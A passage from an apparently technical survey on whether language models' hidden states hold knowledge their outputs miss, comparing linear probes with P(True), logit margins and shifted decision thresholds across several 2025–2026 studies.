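| Volvo against BMW engines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
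| Volvo against Stellantis | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses against BMW | no | no | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses against BMW Group | no | no | tie | yes |
| Volvo Buses against BMW engines | no | no | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses against Stellantis | no | no | yes | yes |
| $K$ | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Only the probe gets $K^* = 1$, although its highest score is 0.465 and a threshold of 0.5 would reject all six answers.

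The example is fairly weak evidence of memory. With so few candidates, a random order would put both right answers on top once in 15 tries. The question also contains the word "Volvo", and, as with the Chevrolet Impala, a product's name can easily reveal its maker. A classifier that counts words would not generally detect that an answer repeats a word from the question, but a probe on hidden states might.

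### How large the gap is

The probe beat all three external scorers on every relation in every model, and all 12 differences were statistically significant. On average, its $K$ was higher than the best external scorer's by 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller run with Qwen3-32B and 200 samples per question, the gap was 12.5%.

These percentages are relative, and they depend as much on the external scorer as on the probe. Because $K$ can't exceed 1, a gap of 57% is possible only if the best external scorer reached 0.64 or less, and random scoring would give 0.5. A large gap can therefore mean that the model's hidden states contain a lot of knowledge, or that the prompt used for comparison worked badly.

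P(True) was the best external scorer in every case. It was the main reason Llama's gap was as small as 14%, since the probe led the other two external scorers by considerably more. Gemma's result is harder to interpret because Gemma takes no system prompt, the separate block of instructions that the other two models received. When Gekhman and colleagues wrote the prompt for answering questions, they found that joining these instructions to the rest of the prompt did not work well enough for Gemma, so they wrote it a new one. For P(True) they used the joined version, which may account for some of Gemma's 57%.

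### Answers that no sample contains

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. This is not surprising for obscure facts, and it doesn't mean that the right answer had a probability of zero. If an answer has probability $p$, the chance that $N$ samples all miss it is

$$(1-p)^N$$

An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from 1,000 samples 37% of the time, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is missing 90% of the time. Drawing more samples soon adds little, because most of them repeat the likely answers. When Mistral answered the questions about authors, the last 200 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers collected.

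Gekhman and colleagues then added the right answer to the candidates by hand and checked how the probe ranked it. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. When they also required the model's probability for the answer to be below 1%, 7.2% of questions remained. They call these cases perfect knowledge that the model fails to express.

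The probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one for nine per cent of all questions, even though none of the thousand sampled answers was right. These are about a sixth of the questions with no right sample. For the other five-sixths, the probe ranked some wrong answer higher, so most of the missing answers do not count as hidden knowledge by this test.

Luck is one possible explanation. A random ranking puts the right answer above 100 wrong ones once in 101 questions, but above five wrong ones once in six. Gekhman and colleagues give no chance rate for $K^*$, but they report about 60 wrong answers for every right one, so luck probably accounts for only a small part of the 9%. Questions with few candidate answers, like the one about the Volvo, are overrepresented in that part.

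A more serious possibility is that the right answer ranks first by elimination. Suppose a model has no information about who married a certain Danish cellist, but its hidden states mark every name it sampled as a poor guess. A name from outside that list might then rank first only because the hidden states contain no evidence against it. Gekhman and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, noting that knowing an answer to be wrong does not guarantee knowing the right one. Ranking all the candidates for a question helps with this when the right answer is among the samples, but helps less when it is the only candidate the model did not produce.

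A direct test, which needs no new training, would add wrong answers that the model also never sampled, such as the husband of another musician in the dataset. If the probe ranked these wrong answers first nearly as often as the real husband, the 9% would reflect elimination. If it rarely did, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may cause the problem by concentrating probability on one answer, making other answers that were plausible under the base model very unlikely. They tested only tuned models. Running the same questions through the base versions would show whether the missing answers appear there.

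### Choosing among the samples

If the probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, it should also be useful for selecting an answer from a model's own samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly by each method. The last column gives the results when the right answer is added by hand wherever the samples lack it.

| | Greedy | Most frequent answer | Chosen by probability | Chosen by probe | Probe, right answer added |
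|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 23.7 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 34.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 18.8 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 22.0 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.7 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| Average | 21.2 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 23.7 | 32.0 |

The probe raises average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7% but requires 1,000 samples. Choosing the sample with the highest probability, without the probe, gets 22.3%. The comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest external scorer, so it doesn't show whether the model could have chosen equally well by checking its samples itself.

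The 32.0% estimates the accuracy the probe could reach if the model could be brought to produce the missing answers as candidates. It is not the accuracy of a usable method, because someone has to know the right answer to add it to the candidates.

Gemma has the largest gap in $K$ and the smallest gain in accuracy, one percentage point. Llama has the smallest gap of the three and gains 3.3 points. Part of the reason is that $K$ depends on how every right answer ranks against every wrong one, while accuracy depends only on the top answer. Suppose a question has two right answers, $c_1$ and $c_2$, and three wrong ones. The order $c_1, w_1, w_2, w_3, c_2$ places the right answer above the wrong one in three of the six pairs, and the order $w_1, c_1, c_2, w_2, w_3$ does so in four. The second order therefore has the higher $K$, even though its top answer is wrong and the first order's is right.

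Repeated sampling therefore has two separate limits. The samples included a right answer for 44.3% of the questions, so even a perfect judge could not exceed that rate. The probe identified the right answer for 23.7%. Some of the difference probably comes from lucky guesses among the samples rather than knowledge the probe missed.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

Recognition counts as knowledge under the working definition used so far, but it requires less information than recall. To say who wrote a novel, a model must find one name among all the names it could produce, whereas ranking a list of candidate authors requires only enough information to separate the right name from the others on the list.

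Training experiments suggest that a model can be in this halfway state. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, so the models could not already have known them. They trained models from four families on ten paraphrases of each fact. At intervals they asked the models either to give the answer or to say whether a proposed answer was correct. Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. For a time, verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero.

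When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the earlier facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. A model can therefore fail to produce an answer because it learned the fact too weakly or because later training partly overwrote it. In both cases, it retains enough to recognize the answer.

A larger model shows the same gap on real facts. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked to check a score, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If two people ask the model to check their conflicting scores, one of which is right, it will accept only the right one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time.

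Comparing 50% with the average of 84% for verification exaggerates the difference, because random guessing gets 50% of yes-or-no questions right but almost no basketball scores. If the model can verify a share $s$ of the scores and guesses at random on the rest, its verification accuracy is $s + (1-s)/2$, so an accuracy of 84% gives $s = 68\%$. This rough correction reduces the gap from 34 to 18 percentage points. Giving the model more reasoning effort did not close it.

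Models may also continue to recognize an outdated answer as correct. Davidson and colleagues changed the answers to some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then produced the new answers instead of the old ones, but still confirmed both as correct. A high score from a verifier, or perhaps from a probe, may therefore mean only that the model has seen the claim before. This matters more for facts that can change, such as who is married to whom, than for facts that don't, such as who wrote a novel.

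The gap between producing and checking answers extends beyond short facts. *UQ* (2025), which tests models on hard questions, found that models' ability to validate answers grows faster than their ability to generate them. But a model that is better at generating is not always better at validating, so neither ability can be used as a measure of the other.

### How much a better prompt might recover

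The three external scorers are a small sample of what a user could try. Gekhman and colleagues used one phrasing of each question, although their definition calls for all of them, because scoring so many answers already took a lot of computation. They did not optimise the instructions, and they write that a carefully crafted one might do significantly better. P(True) used a single prompt with no worked examples and no thinking, whereas the probe learned from 2,000 questions with labelled answers. A more even comparison would give the prompt some of those labels as examples, or fine-tune the model on them to output "A" or "B".

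The prompts also never let the model compare two answers. $K$ is computed over pairs of answers, but each answer is scored separately. In the Volvo example, P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980. A prompt that named both and asked which was right might have separated them. Hu and Levy's models did better when the prompt showed two sentences side by side. An experimenter would have to ask each question with the answers in both orders to control for a preference for the first option.

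Work on multiple-choice tests has left out the same comparison. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) scored each answer by how far its hidden state lies along one direction computed from fifty labelled questions. This beat scoring by answer probability by up to 32 percentage points on two tests of science and general knowledge. But answer probability also scores each option by itself, so the result doesn't show whether the direction would beat a prompt that lists the options and asks the model to pick one. Listing a thousand possible spouses in a prompt isn't feasible, but asking about pairs or short lists is.

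The advantage of hidden states seems to shrink when they are compared with stronger output-based methods. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several kinds of output information before adding hidden states. On a test of whether identifiers exist, adding hidden states raised the AUC by 0.0016 for a Qwen model and 0.0040 for a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were 0.0289 and 0.0596, respectively. All four gains were statistically reliable but much smaller than the gaps in *Inside-Out*. However, the paper tested error detection across many questions, whereas *Inside-Out* ranked the answers to each question.

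Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that most hidden knowledge is already present in the logits, but a badly placed decision threshold keeps it out of the answers (see the next section). A shifted threshold can't explain the gaps in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every candidate's margin doesn't change their order, and so doesn't change $K$. The paper's other objection applies more directly to *Inside-Out*. When models wrote out their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The word-count test in *Inside-Out* addresses part of this objection, but it doesn't measure length or format.

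### Later evidence for and against

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) offers support from another field. It used a linear model on hidden states, trained with a few dozen labelled examples, to estimate economic statistics. The estimates were often closer to the true figures than the language model's own text answers, especially for less common statistics, and this held for models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. However, the comparison is with written answers, which are a weaker baseline than P(True).

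Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about its own knowledge that another model's hidden states lack. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on another model's hidden states mostly did just as well, perhaps because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. On the questions where they differed, probes on the model's own hidden states did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics. Hidden states therefore seem to contain a modest amount of information about a model's own memory for facts, but it is easy to confuse with how hard a question is.

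The strongest claim on the other side comes from *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), which tested five open models on a much larger set of facts, 791,060 from Arabic Wikipedia. Aijaz and colleagues asked about each fact in Arabic and in English and sampled eight answers per question. They labelled a fact unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of its answers were right. Depending on the model and language, 67 to 93% of the facts were unknown. For 91 to 98% of these, none of the eight answers was right. Aijaz and colleagues conclude that there is no sizable store of facts that the models know but don't state.

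Eight samples are too few to establish that. An answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear in eight samples less than 1% of the time, and the answers at issue in *Inside-Out* did not appear in a thousand samples. Aijaz and colleagues also point out that a probe can detect from a model's hidden state, before the model answers, whether it knows a fact. But their probe was not given the candidate answers, so it could not show whether the model would have recognised the right one.

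Their better evidence is the overlap between models. Of the Arabic-language facts unknown to at least one of two models from different families, 75 to 91% were unknown to both. Missing training data would produce this pattern. Much of the overlap is expected by chance, given how many facts are unknown to each model, but it was still 7 to 29 percentage points higher than chance would give. This fits reasonably well with *Inside-Out*, where the probe also failed to rank the right answer first for most of the questions on which sampling had failed.

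A thousand samples from one prompt also cover less than they seem to, because they all come from the same distribution. When one sentence failed to elicit a fact from BERT, a different sentence often made the right answer its top prediction. A user could ask Gemma for ten companies that make buses and then ask which of them made the B58, and "Volvo Buses" might become a likely candidate without the user supplying it. Thinking before answering may have a similar effect. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that thinking raised the share of questions with at least one right answer among up to 100 samples, including on questions chosen the same way as those in *Inside-Out*.

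## A correct verdict lost at the decision threshold

When a probe does better than a model's own answers, the information missing from those answers may already be in the logits. On a yes-or-no question, the margin is the YES logit minus the NO logit. Under greedy decoding, the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, so zero is the decision threshold.

Suppose a model checks three true statements, with margins of 9, 8 and 6, and three false ones, with margins of 7, 5 and 4. All six margins are above zero, so the model always answers YES and is right half the time, no better than chance. Yet the true statement has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs of one true and one false statement, which is an AUC of 0.89. Answering YES only above 5.5 would get five of the six right, with the false statement at 7 as the only error.

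The ranking is hard to see in the probabilities. If YES and NO are the only possible answers, a margin of $m$ gives

$$P(\text{YES}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

A margin of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98%, and a margin of 9 to more than 99.9%. A user who reads these probabilities as confidence would conclude that the model is almost certain of all six statements.

### Twelve hundred answers, all YES

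Villuri and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, an instruction-tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. They wrote prompts from 600 logic exercises, covering 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas each. Each exercise lists premises and a candidate conclusion, and the model must say in one word whether the conclusion follows. The model saw each exercise twice, once with the valid conclusion and once with a version made invalid by a single edit. Most edits turned a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse.

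The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 further invalid conclusions, and reordering the options in the prompt changed nothing. But its margins separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. They all lay above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. (In the toy example, the average is 3.8 standard deviations above zero.)

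A linear probe on the hidden states reached an AUC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 proof structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this with each structure as the test, so the probe could not succeed by memorising structures.

The probe's score partly reflects how plausible the conclusion sounds, since a probe on hidden states from prompts without the premises still reached 0.817. For conclusions in which the edit only swapped who did what to whom, using the same words, the probe without the premises fell to 0.592, while the probe with them reached 0.915. The model had therefore checked the conclusion against the premises to some extent before it answered YES.

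The difference between 0.887 and 0.964 looks small, and Villuri and colleagues call what only the probe recovers "real but thin". It looks larger as accuracy. If the scores of valid and invalid conclusions follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right), \qquad \text{best accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

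where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its centre. An AUC of 0.887 gives a $d$ of 1.7 and a best accuracy of about 80%. An AUC of 0.964 gives a $d$ of 2.5 and about 90%. The measured accuracies fit this well: 81.0% for the margin with a better threshold and 89.8% for the probe. A better threshold therefore recovers 31 of the 40 points between the model's answers and the probe, and the other nine need something more.

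### Three reasons for a useless answer

If a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe helps to find out why.

| Explanation | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated: the logits rank the items well, but the threshold is in the wrong place | high | high | move the threshold |
| Concealed: the hidden states contain the verdict, but the margin doesn't reflect it | near 0.5 | high | use the model's internals |
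| Absent: a linear probe finds no verdict either | low | low | none that only reads the model |

The logic test is mainly a case of miscalibration. Villuri and colleagues built this second test to check that their probes don't find knowledge everywhere. An ant makes moves such as "3 units left" on a grid, and the model must confirm or reject a proposed final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another ant with the same number of moves, so the position alone can't be used to tell true from false. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

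The 0.6B model again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, its margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. By the formula above, the best threshold on those margins would be only about 56% accurate, compared with about 65% for the probe. This gap is the paper's closest example of a concealed verdict, and it occurs where the model can only partly do the task. A threshold may explain less when a model is weak at a task.

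In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a base model with 9 billion parameters answered "yes" to nearly everything, although linear probes decoded the right answer from its hidden states with an AUC of 0.92 or more on short chains of reasoning. On reworded problems, the AUC at one layer fell from 0.98 for chains of length 16 to 0.54, close to chance, for length 256. According to the paper, the answer could still be present in a form that a linear probe misses. A model might also work out an answer in writing that it can't compute in a single pass.

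### Moving the threshold

If a misplaced threshold is the main problem, then moving it should help nearly as much as anything else that leaves the ranking alone. These are the results for the 0.6B model on the logic test:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Default answer | 50.0 |
| One fitted threshold | 81.0 |
| Four worked examples | 81.4 |
| Thinking (up to 2,048 tokens) | 90.2 |
| Probe, without thinking | 89.8 |

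Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 proof structures and tested it on the thirtieth, as they had done with the probe. The fitted threshold was a margin of about 2.93 each time, which means accepting a conclusion only if the probability of YES is above roughly 95%. The median margin worked equally well as a threshold and needed no labels. However, using it relies on knowing that half of the conclusions are valid, and a user checking real claims wouldn't know what share of them is true.

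The four worked examples did much the same thing as the fitted threshold. Villuri and colleagues measured the margins of the same 1,120 trials with and without the examples:

| | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin, in standard deviations from zero | +4.64 | +0.01 |
| Margins above zero | 100% | 52.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.880 | 0.893 |

The examples moved the average margin almost exactly onto the threshold. The rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.79, so the order of some trials changed, but the ranking overall improved only slightly. The examples seem to have taught the model very little about logic. A misplaced threshold may also explain why the base version of Mistral did so badly when asked whether sentences were plausible.

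Examples are also more practical when a provider hides the logits. Sampling could in principle reveal the margins, but the model answers NO only about once in 400 samples at a margin of 6, and about once in 8,000 at a margin of 9. Ranking statements this way would take very many samples, whereas four examples fit in a single prompt.

Accuracy with thinking was 90.2%, well above what any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so thinking must improve the ranking of the trials. The probe's accuracy was similar, at 89.8%, but the two methods may not have been correct on the same trials.

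### Examples can also misplace the threshold

Research on prompting had already found this bias without looking inside a model. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied GPT-3, an early large base model, on tasks such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Changing only the order of four worked examples moved the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3% to 93.4%. The paper traced such swings to the model favouring labels frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words common in ordinary text. After three positive examples and then one negative, the model called nearly 90% of the reviews negative.

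The biases mostly shifted all the probabilities in the same direction. With one prompt, GPT-3 called far too many reviews positive, but it would have been right 94% of the time if "positive" had required a probability of 68% instead of 50%. Worked examples can move the best threshold away from 50% as easily as towards it, and a few-shot score on its own doesn't show which has happened.

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no labelled data. They replaced the review with "N/A", which has no sentiment. GPT-3 still rated it 61.8% positive. They then divided each label's probability for a review by its probability for "N/A". A review rated 60% positive gets 0.60/0.618, or 0.97, for "positive" and 0.40/0.382, or 1.05, for "negative", so the verdict becomes negative. The method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

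On the logic test, the same correction reached only 55.9%. Bias estimates from different meaningless inputs differed by as much as two standard deviations. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the model's lean towards YES depends on having a real conclusion to judge. The lean also depends on the wording of the question, so in practice each prompt needs its own threshold. A threshold fitted on one wording gave 77 to 83% accuracy on wordings with a similar average margin, but 63 to 75% on those where the average differed by two standard deviations.

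*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly biased towards yes and others towards no. Its baseline compares a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes with its accuracy on those whose correct answer is no, and takes the lower of the two. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores zero, whereas averaging the two accuracies would give it 50%.

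### Larger models, other labels and base models

The threshold problem on the logic test had disappeared at 4 billion parameters.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy when only YES and NO are allowed (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold (%) | 81.0 | 92.7 | 94.2 |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
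| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's free answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of the 1,200 contained neither YES nor NO. Of the remaining answers, 93.7% were correct. A benchmark that reports only the overall accuracy of 84.8% would make the larger model look worse at logic.

The probe's lead over the margin shrinks to about 0.01 in the larger models. Even so, the probe was right in 63% of the 82 cases that the 4B model got wrong. It was also wrong in about 30 cases that the model got right, so its overall accuracy was 95.0%, compared with the model's 93.2%. A user who had only the two verdicts could not tell which to trust when they disagreed.

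Villuri and colleagues then varied the prompt for five models from three families, using three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, such as YES and NO, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Arithmetic explains some of this correlation, since a model whose margins all lie on one side of zero must score 50%. The more informative result is that the margin's AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording on a yes-or-no task may therefore come from a moving threshold.

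The remaining 30 combinations used arbitrary symbols, for example "B" if the conclusion follows and "A" if it doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above nearly every valid one. No threshold can fix an inverted ranking, but swapping the two labels would give an AUC of 0.97. Villuri and colleagues attribute the inversion to the model connecting the verdict with the wrong symbol. The inversion fits none of the three explanations in the table above, and a few questions with known answers would detect it.

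Instruction tuning didn't create the lean towards YES, even though it rewards agreeable answers. The base version of the 0.6B model also answered YES to nearly everything, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero and an AUC of 0.91. The base 4B model's margins were centred near zero, and its accuracy was 91.4%. Tuning may have made the lean worse in the 0.6B model, where the average margin is 4.6 standard deviations above zero after tuning, but the two versions received prompts in different formats. When the tuned 0.6B model was given the base model's prompt, the AUC of its margin fell to 0.60.

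### When the model writes its own answer

Villuri and colleagues chose one-word answers so that a probe couldn't use length or style to predict whether an answer was correct. In an earlier test, the models wrote the conclusions themselves. Probes seemed to predict which conclusions were correct, but so did ten visible features of the text.

With correctness judged by keyword matching, the ten features reached an AUC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When two large language models judged the 4B model's conclusions by a strict standard instead, the features reached 0.947 and the probe only 0.818. The models being tested mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so bad answers were easy to recognize from the text. The keyword labels counted 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, compared with 5.5% under the judges' strict standard. They also depended on the wording of the answer,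 so a probe that picked up wording could predict them. Before the model had written anything, four measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises, predicted success better than the probes did.

The hidden states may still have contained information about correctness, but this experiment could not have shown that they contained more than the text did. The same caution applies to facts. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted whether small models would answer correctly 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline built from the question and its category, but 2.5 points worse on obscure questions alone. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* found a more durable advantage on multiple-choice questions. For Llama, adding hidden states raised AUC by 0.060, and by a smaller but still statistically reliable 0.039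 when the baseline also included the full text of the response.

### More than two options

With four options there are four logits to compare, and a model can favour one of them regardless of the question. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained linear probes to pick the right option from a model's hidden state just before it answers. These are some of their results, in per cent correct:

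| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Its probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Its probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.9 | 90.9 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 65.2 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| GSM8k (word problems in arithmetic) | 47.8 | 50.3 | 32.6 | 36.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8 | 80.1 | 56.7 | 76.3 |
| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | 83.2 | 92.5 | 59.9 | 89.1 |

The probes barely helped on tests of knowledge but helped a great deal on misconceptions and stereotypes. On arithmetic, changing the format mattered far more than the probe. Qwen got 91.6% of the GSM8k problems right when it wrote its answer without being given any options.

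Park and colleagues compared their probe with the logits only by checking whether both favoured the same option and how far apart their probabilities were. They didn't fit an offset for each option, so their results don't show how much of the gap a better threshold would close. A simple preference for one letter is unlikely to explain the gap, because they tried 32 prompt formats, kept the one with the most balanced choices, and presented each question with its options in several orders.

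A bias against one kind of answer could remain despite all of these precautions. For about half of the BBQ questions, the right answer is "undetermined" because the text doesn't settle the matter. Llama chose that option 13 to 27% of the time and the probes 38 to 51%. Adding a constant to the logit of whichever letter stands for "undetermined" would be equivalent to moving the threshold to 5.5 in the toy example. If that closed most of the gap between Llama and the probes, Llama's problem would be a bias against answering "undetermined" rather than a verdict that its logits fail to reflect.

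Park and colleagues also tried to make the models use what the probe had found. They trained a second probe to predict the option that the model was about to choose, and then changed the hidden state $h$ as little as possible to a new state $h'$ for which the two probes agree:

$$W_{\text{pred}}^{\top} h' = W_{\text{know}}^{\top} h$$

Here $W_{\text{know}}$ holds the weights of the probe for the right answer and $W_{\text{pred}}$ those of the probe for the model's choice. (The full version also includes constant terms and a factor that strengthens the change.) The intervention raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. This shows that a model will act on such a verdict once someone writes it into the right place. But the verdict comes from a probe trained on labelled answers, so the improvement can't show that the model could have used the information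 without the intervention.

A further doubt about TruthfulQA is that some of the probe's lead in the table above may come from learning what a true answer on this test tends to look like. Armstrong and colleagues first compared their hidden-state direction with a method that scored each option separately. They have since compared it with a model that sees lettered options and picks one, and have retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The direction did worse than the best lettered output in all 36 comparisons on tests of knowledge. It did better on TruthfulQA, but the text of the answers alone explained most of that advantage.

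### Probes compared only with spoken answers

Other reports of a large gap leave out the logits. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to classify requests to an assistant by whether each request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or reasoning, and whether it changes anything in the world. Probes got all three labels right for 92.5 to 94.8% of the requests. After four worked examples, the models' written answers got all three right for 54 to 69%.

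The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, and a classifier trained on the same requests without any language model got 86.0% right by counting words and letter sequences. So most of the probes' lead over the written answers could come from learning the researchers' labelling rules, which include the rule that "find a hotel" doesn't change anything even if the user means to book one. Hidden states did add something, since the probes scored 58 to 62% on requests with misleading wording and the word-based classifier scored 36%. But Choo and colleagues compared the probes with parsed text, not with the logits of the labels, so a misplaced threshold remains possible. For Llama, the gap between the probes and the written answers was 18 points on the need for outside information and only one point on changes to the world. A good first check for a misplaced threshold would be the share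 of requests that Llama labelled as needing outside information.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, report an even larger gap on questions about cause and effect whose evidence contradicts common sense. A probe recovered the answer that the evidence supports about 97% of the time, while the model's Yes or No answer was right about half the time. They attribute this gap to the model falling back on common sense. But a model that always answered Yes would also be right half the time if the correct answers were evenly split. The AUC of the margin would help to separate these explanations.

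### How far this explains the gap on open factual questions

The average gap of 40% on factual questions could come from a bias that differs between candidate answers, but not from one that shifts them all equally. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 often answered factual prompts with common names such as "America" when the right answer was rare. In effect, each candidate answer has its own threshold, which is lower for common answers.

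Their correction for facts uses only output probabilities. It divides the probability of each answer by the probability the model gives that answer when the subject is removed, as in "N/A was born in". In the invented example of the bridge engineer, the model gave Leeds 60% and Halifax 40%. Suppose that without the engineer's name, it gives Leeds 75% and Halifax 25%. The ratios are then 0.8 for Leeds and 1.6 for Halifax. The name made Halifax more likely and Leeds less likely, so the corrected answer is Halifax.

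The experiment that found the 40% gap included no such correction. Its best output-based method asked the model to judge one candidate at a time, which might give a well-known name a high score for almost any question. Repeating each judgement with the subject removed would measure this effect. The method also used the letters "A" and "B" as labels, and the 4B model's inverted margins show that arbitrary letters can badly distort scores. A complete inversion is unlikely, because the method beat the other two output-based scores for every model, but partial confusion between the labels could have lowered its performance. Both problems would make the hidden states look better by comparison. Nobody has shown how much of the gap would remain without them.

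### Beyond small models and synthetic tasks

Villuri and colleagues used artificial tasks in English and no model larger than 8 billion parameters. On the logic test, the lean towards YES had disappeared at 4 billion parameters, so the threshold may matter less for today's large models on simple checks. GPT 5.4 made both kinds of mistake at fairly similar rates when it checked basketball scores, which suggests its threshold was close to where it should be. A harder task or an unusual prompt could still move the threshold.

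*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested larger models on a more realistic task. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b gave a single Yes or No verdict on whether programs they had written were correct, and the researchers tried to predict which verdicts were right. For the Qwen model, a probe on the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict beat the verdict's probability by 0.11 in AUC, and by 0.09 on programming languages absent from the probe's training data. For gpt-oss-20b, no method was consistently best.

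This lead is larger than the one Villuri and colleagues found at 0.6 billion parameters, but part of it could again come from a misplaced threshold. The probability of a verdict depends on how far its margin is from zero. If the right threshold were 2, a wrong Yes at a margin of 1.5 would get a higher probability than a right No at −1. Campos and colleagues adjusted only the temperature, which scales the margins but doesn't move the threshold from zero.

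They also predicted whether the programs themselves were correct. These predictions transferred fairly well between benchmarks, but largely because they identified problems on which the model tends to fail. They were much weaker at ranking several programs written for the same problem, which is the kind of comparison the measure of hidden factual knowledge requires.

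## Facts recalled only after thinking

Thinking also makes a large difference on questions that involve no steps, such as where someone was born. This is harder to explain than the improvement on the logic test, where the model could write down the steps of each problem. Two linked studies from early 2026 tried to measure the effect and explain it.

### Encoded facts and known facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish facts a model never stored from facts it stored but can't access. The test uses only the models' answers, so it also works on closed models.

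Each fact comes from a Wikipedia passage. One passage describes how three former members of Friends Again and a bassist formed the band Love and Money in Glasgow in 1985, and it stops just before the bassist's name, Bobby Paterson. If a model can complete the passage, or answer a question placed at the end of it, the fact counts as encoded. Thinking stays off during this test so that the model can't work out the answer.

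The model then gets four questions without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the bassist, and two reverse questions ask which band Bobby Paterson formed with the three former members of Friends Again. In each pair, one question uses Wikipedia's wording and the other is more casual.

For every task the model gives eight answers, and another model grades them. The grade of a task $q$ leaves out answers that are too vague to judge:

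$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{incorrect answers}}$$

A fact is encoded if $g(q) > 0.5$ on at least one of the two passage tasks, and known if $g(q) > 0.5$ on all four questions. Calderon and colleagues ask the four questions with and without thinking, which gives five profiles.

They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts and collected about 4.5 million answers, including answers to four multiple-choice questions added for each fact. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

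| Profile | Encoded? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | either | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
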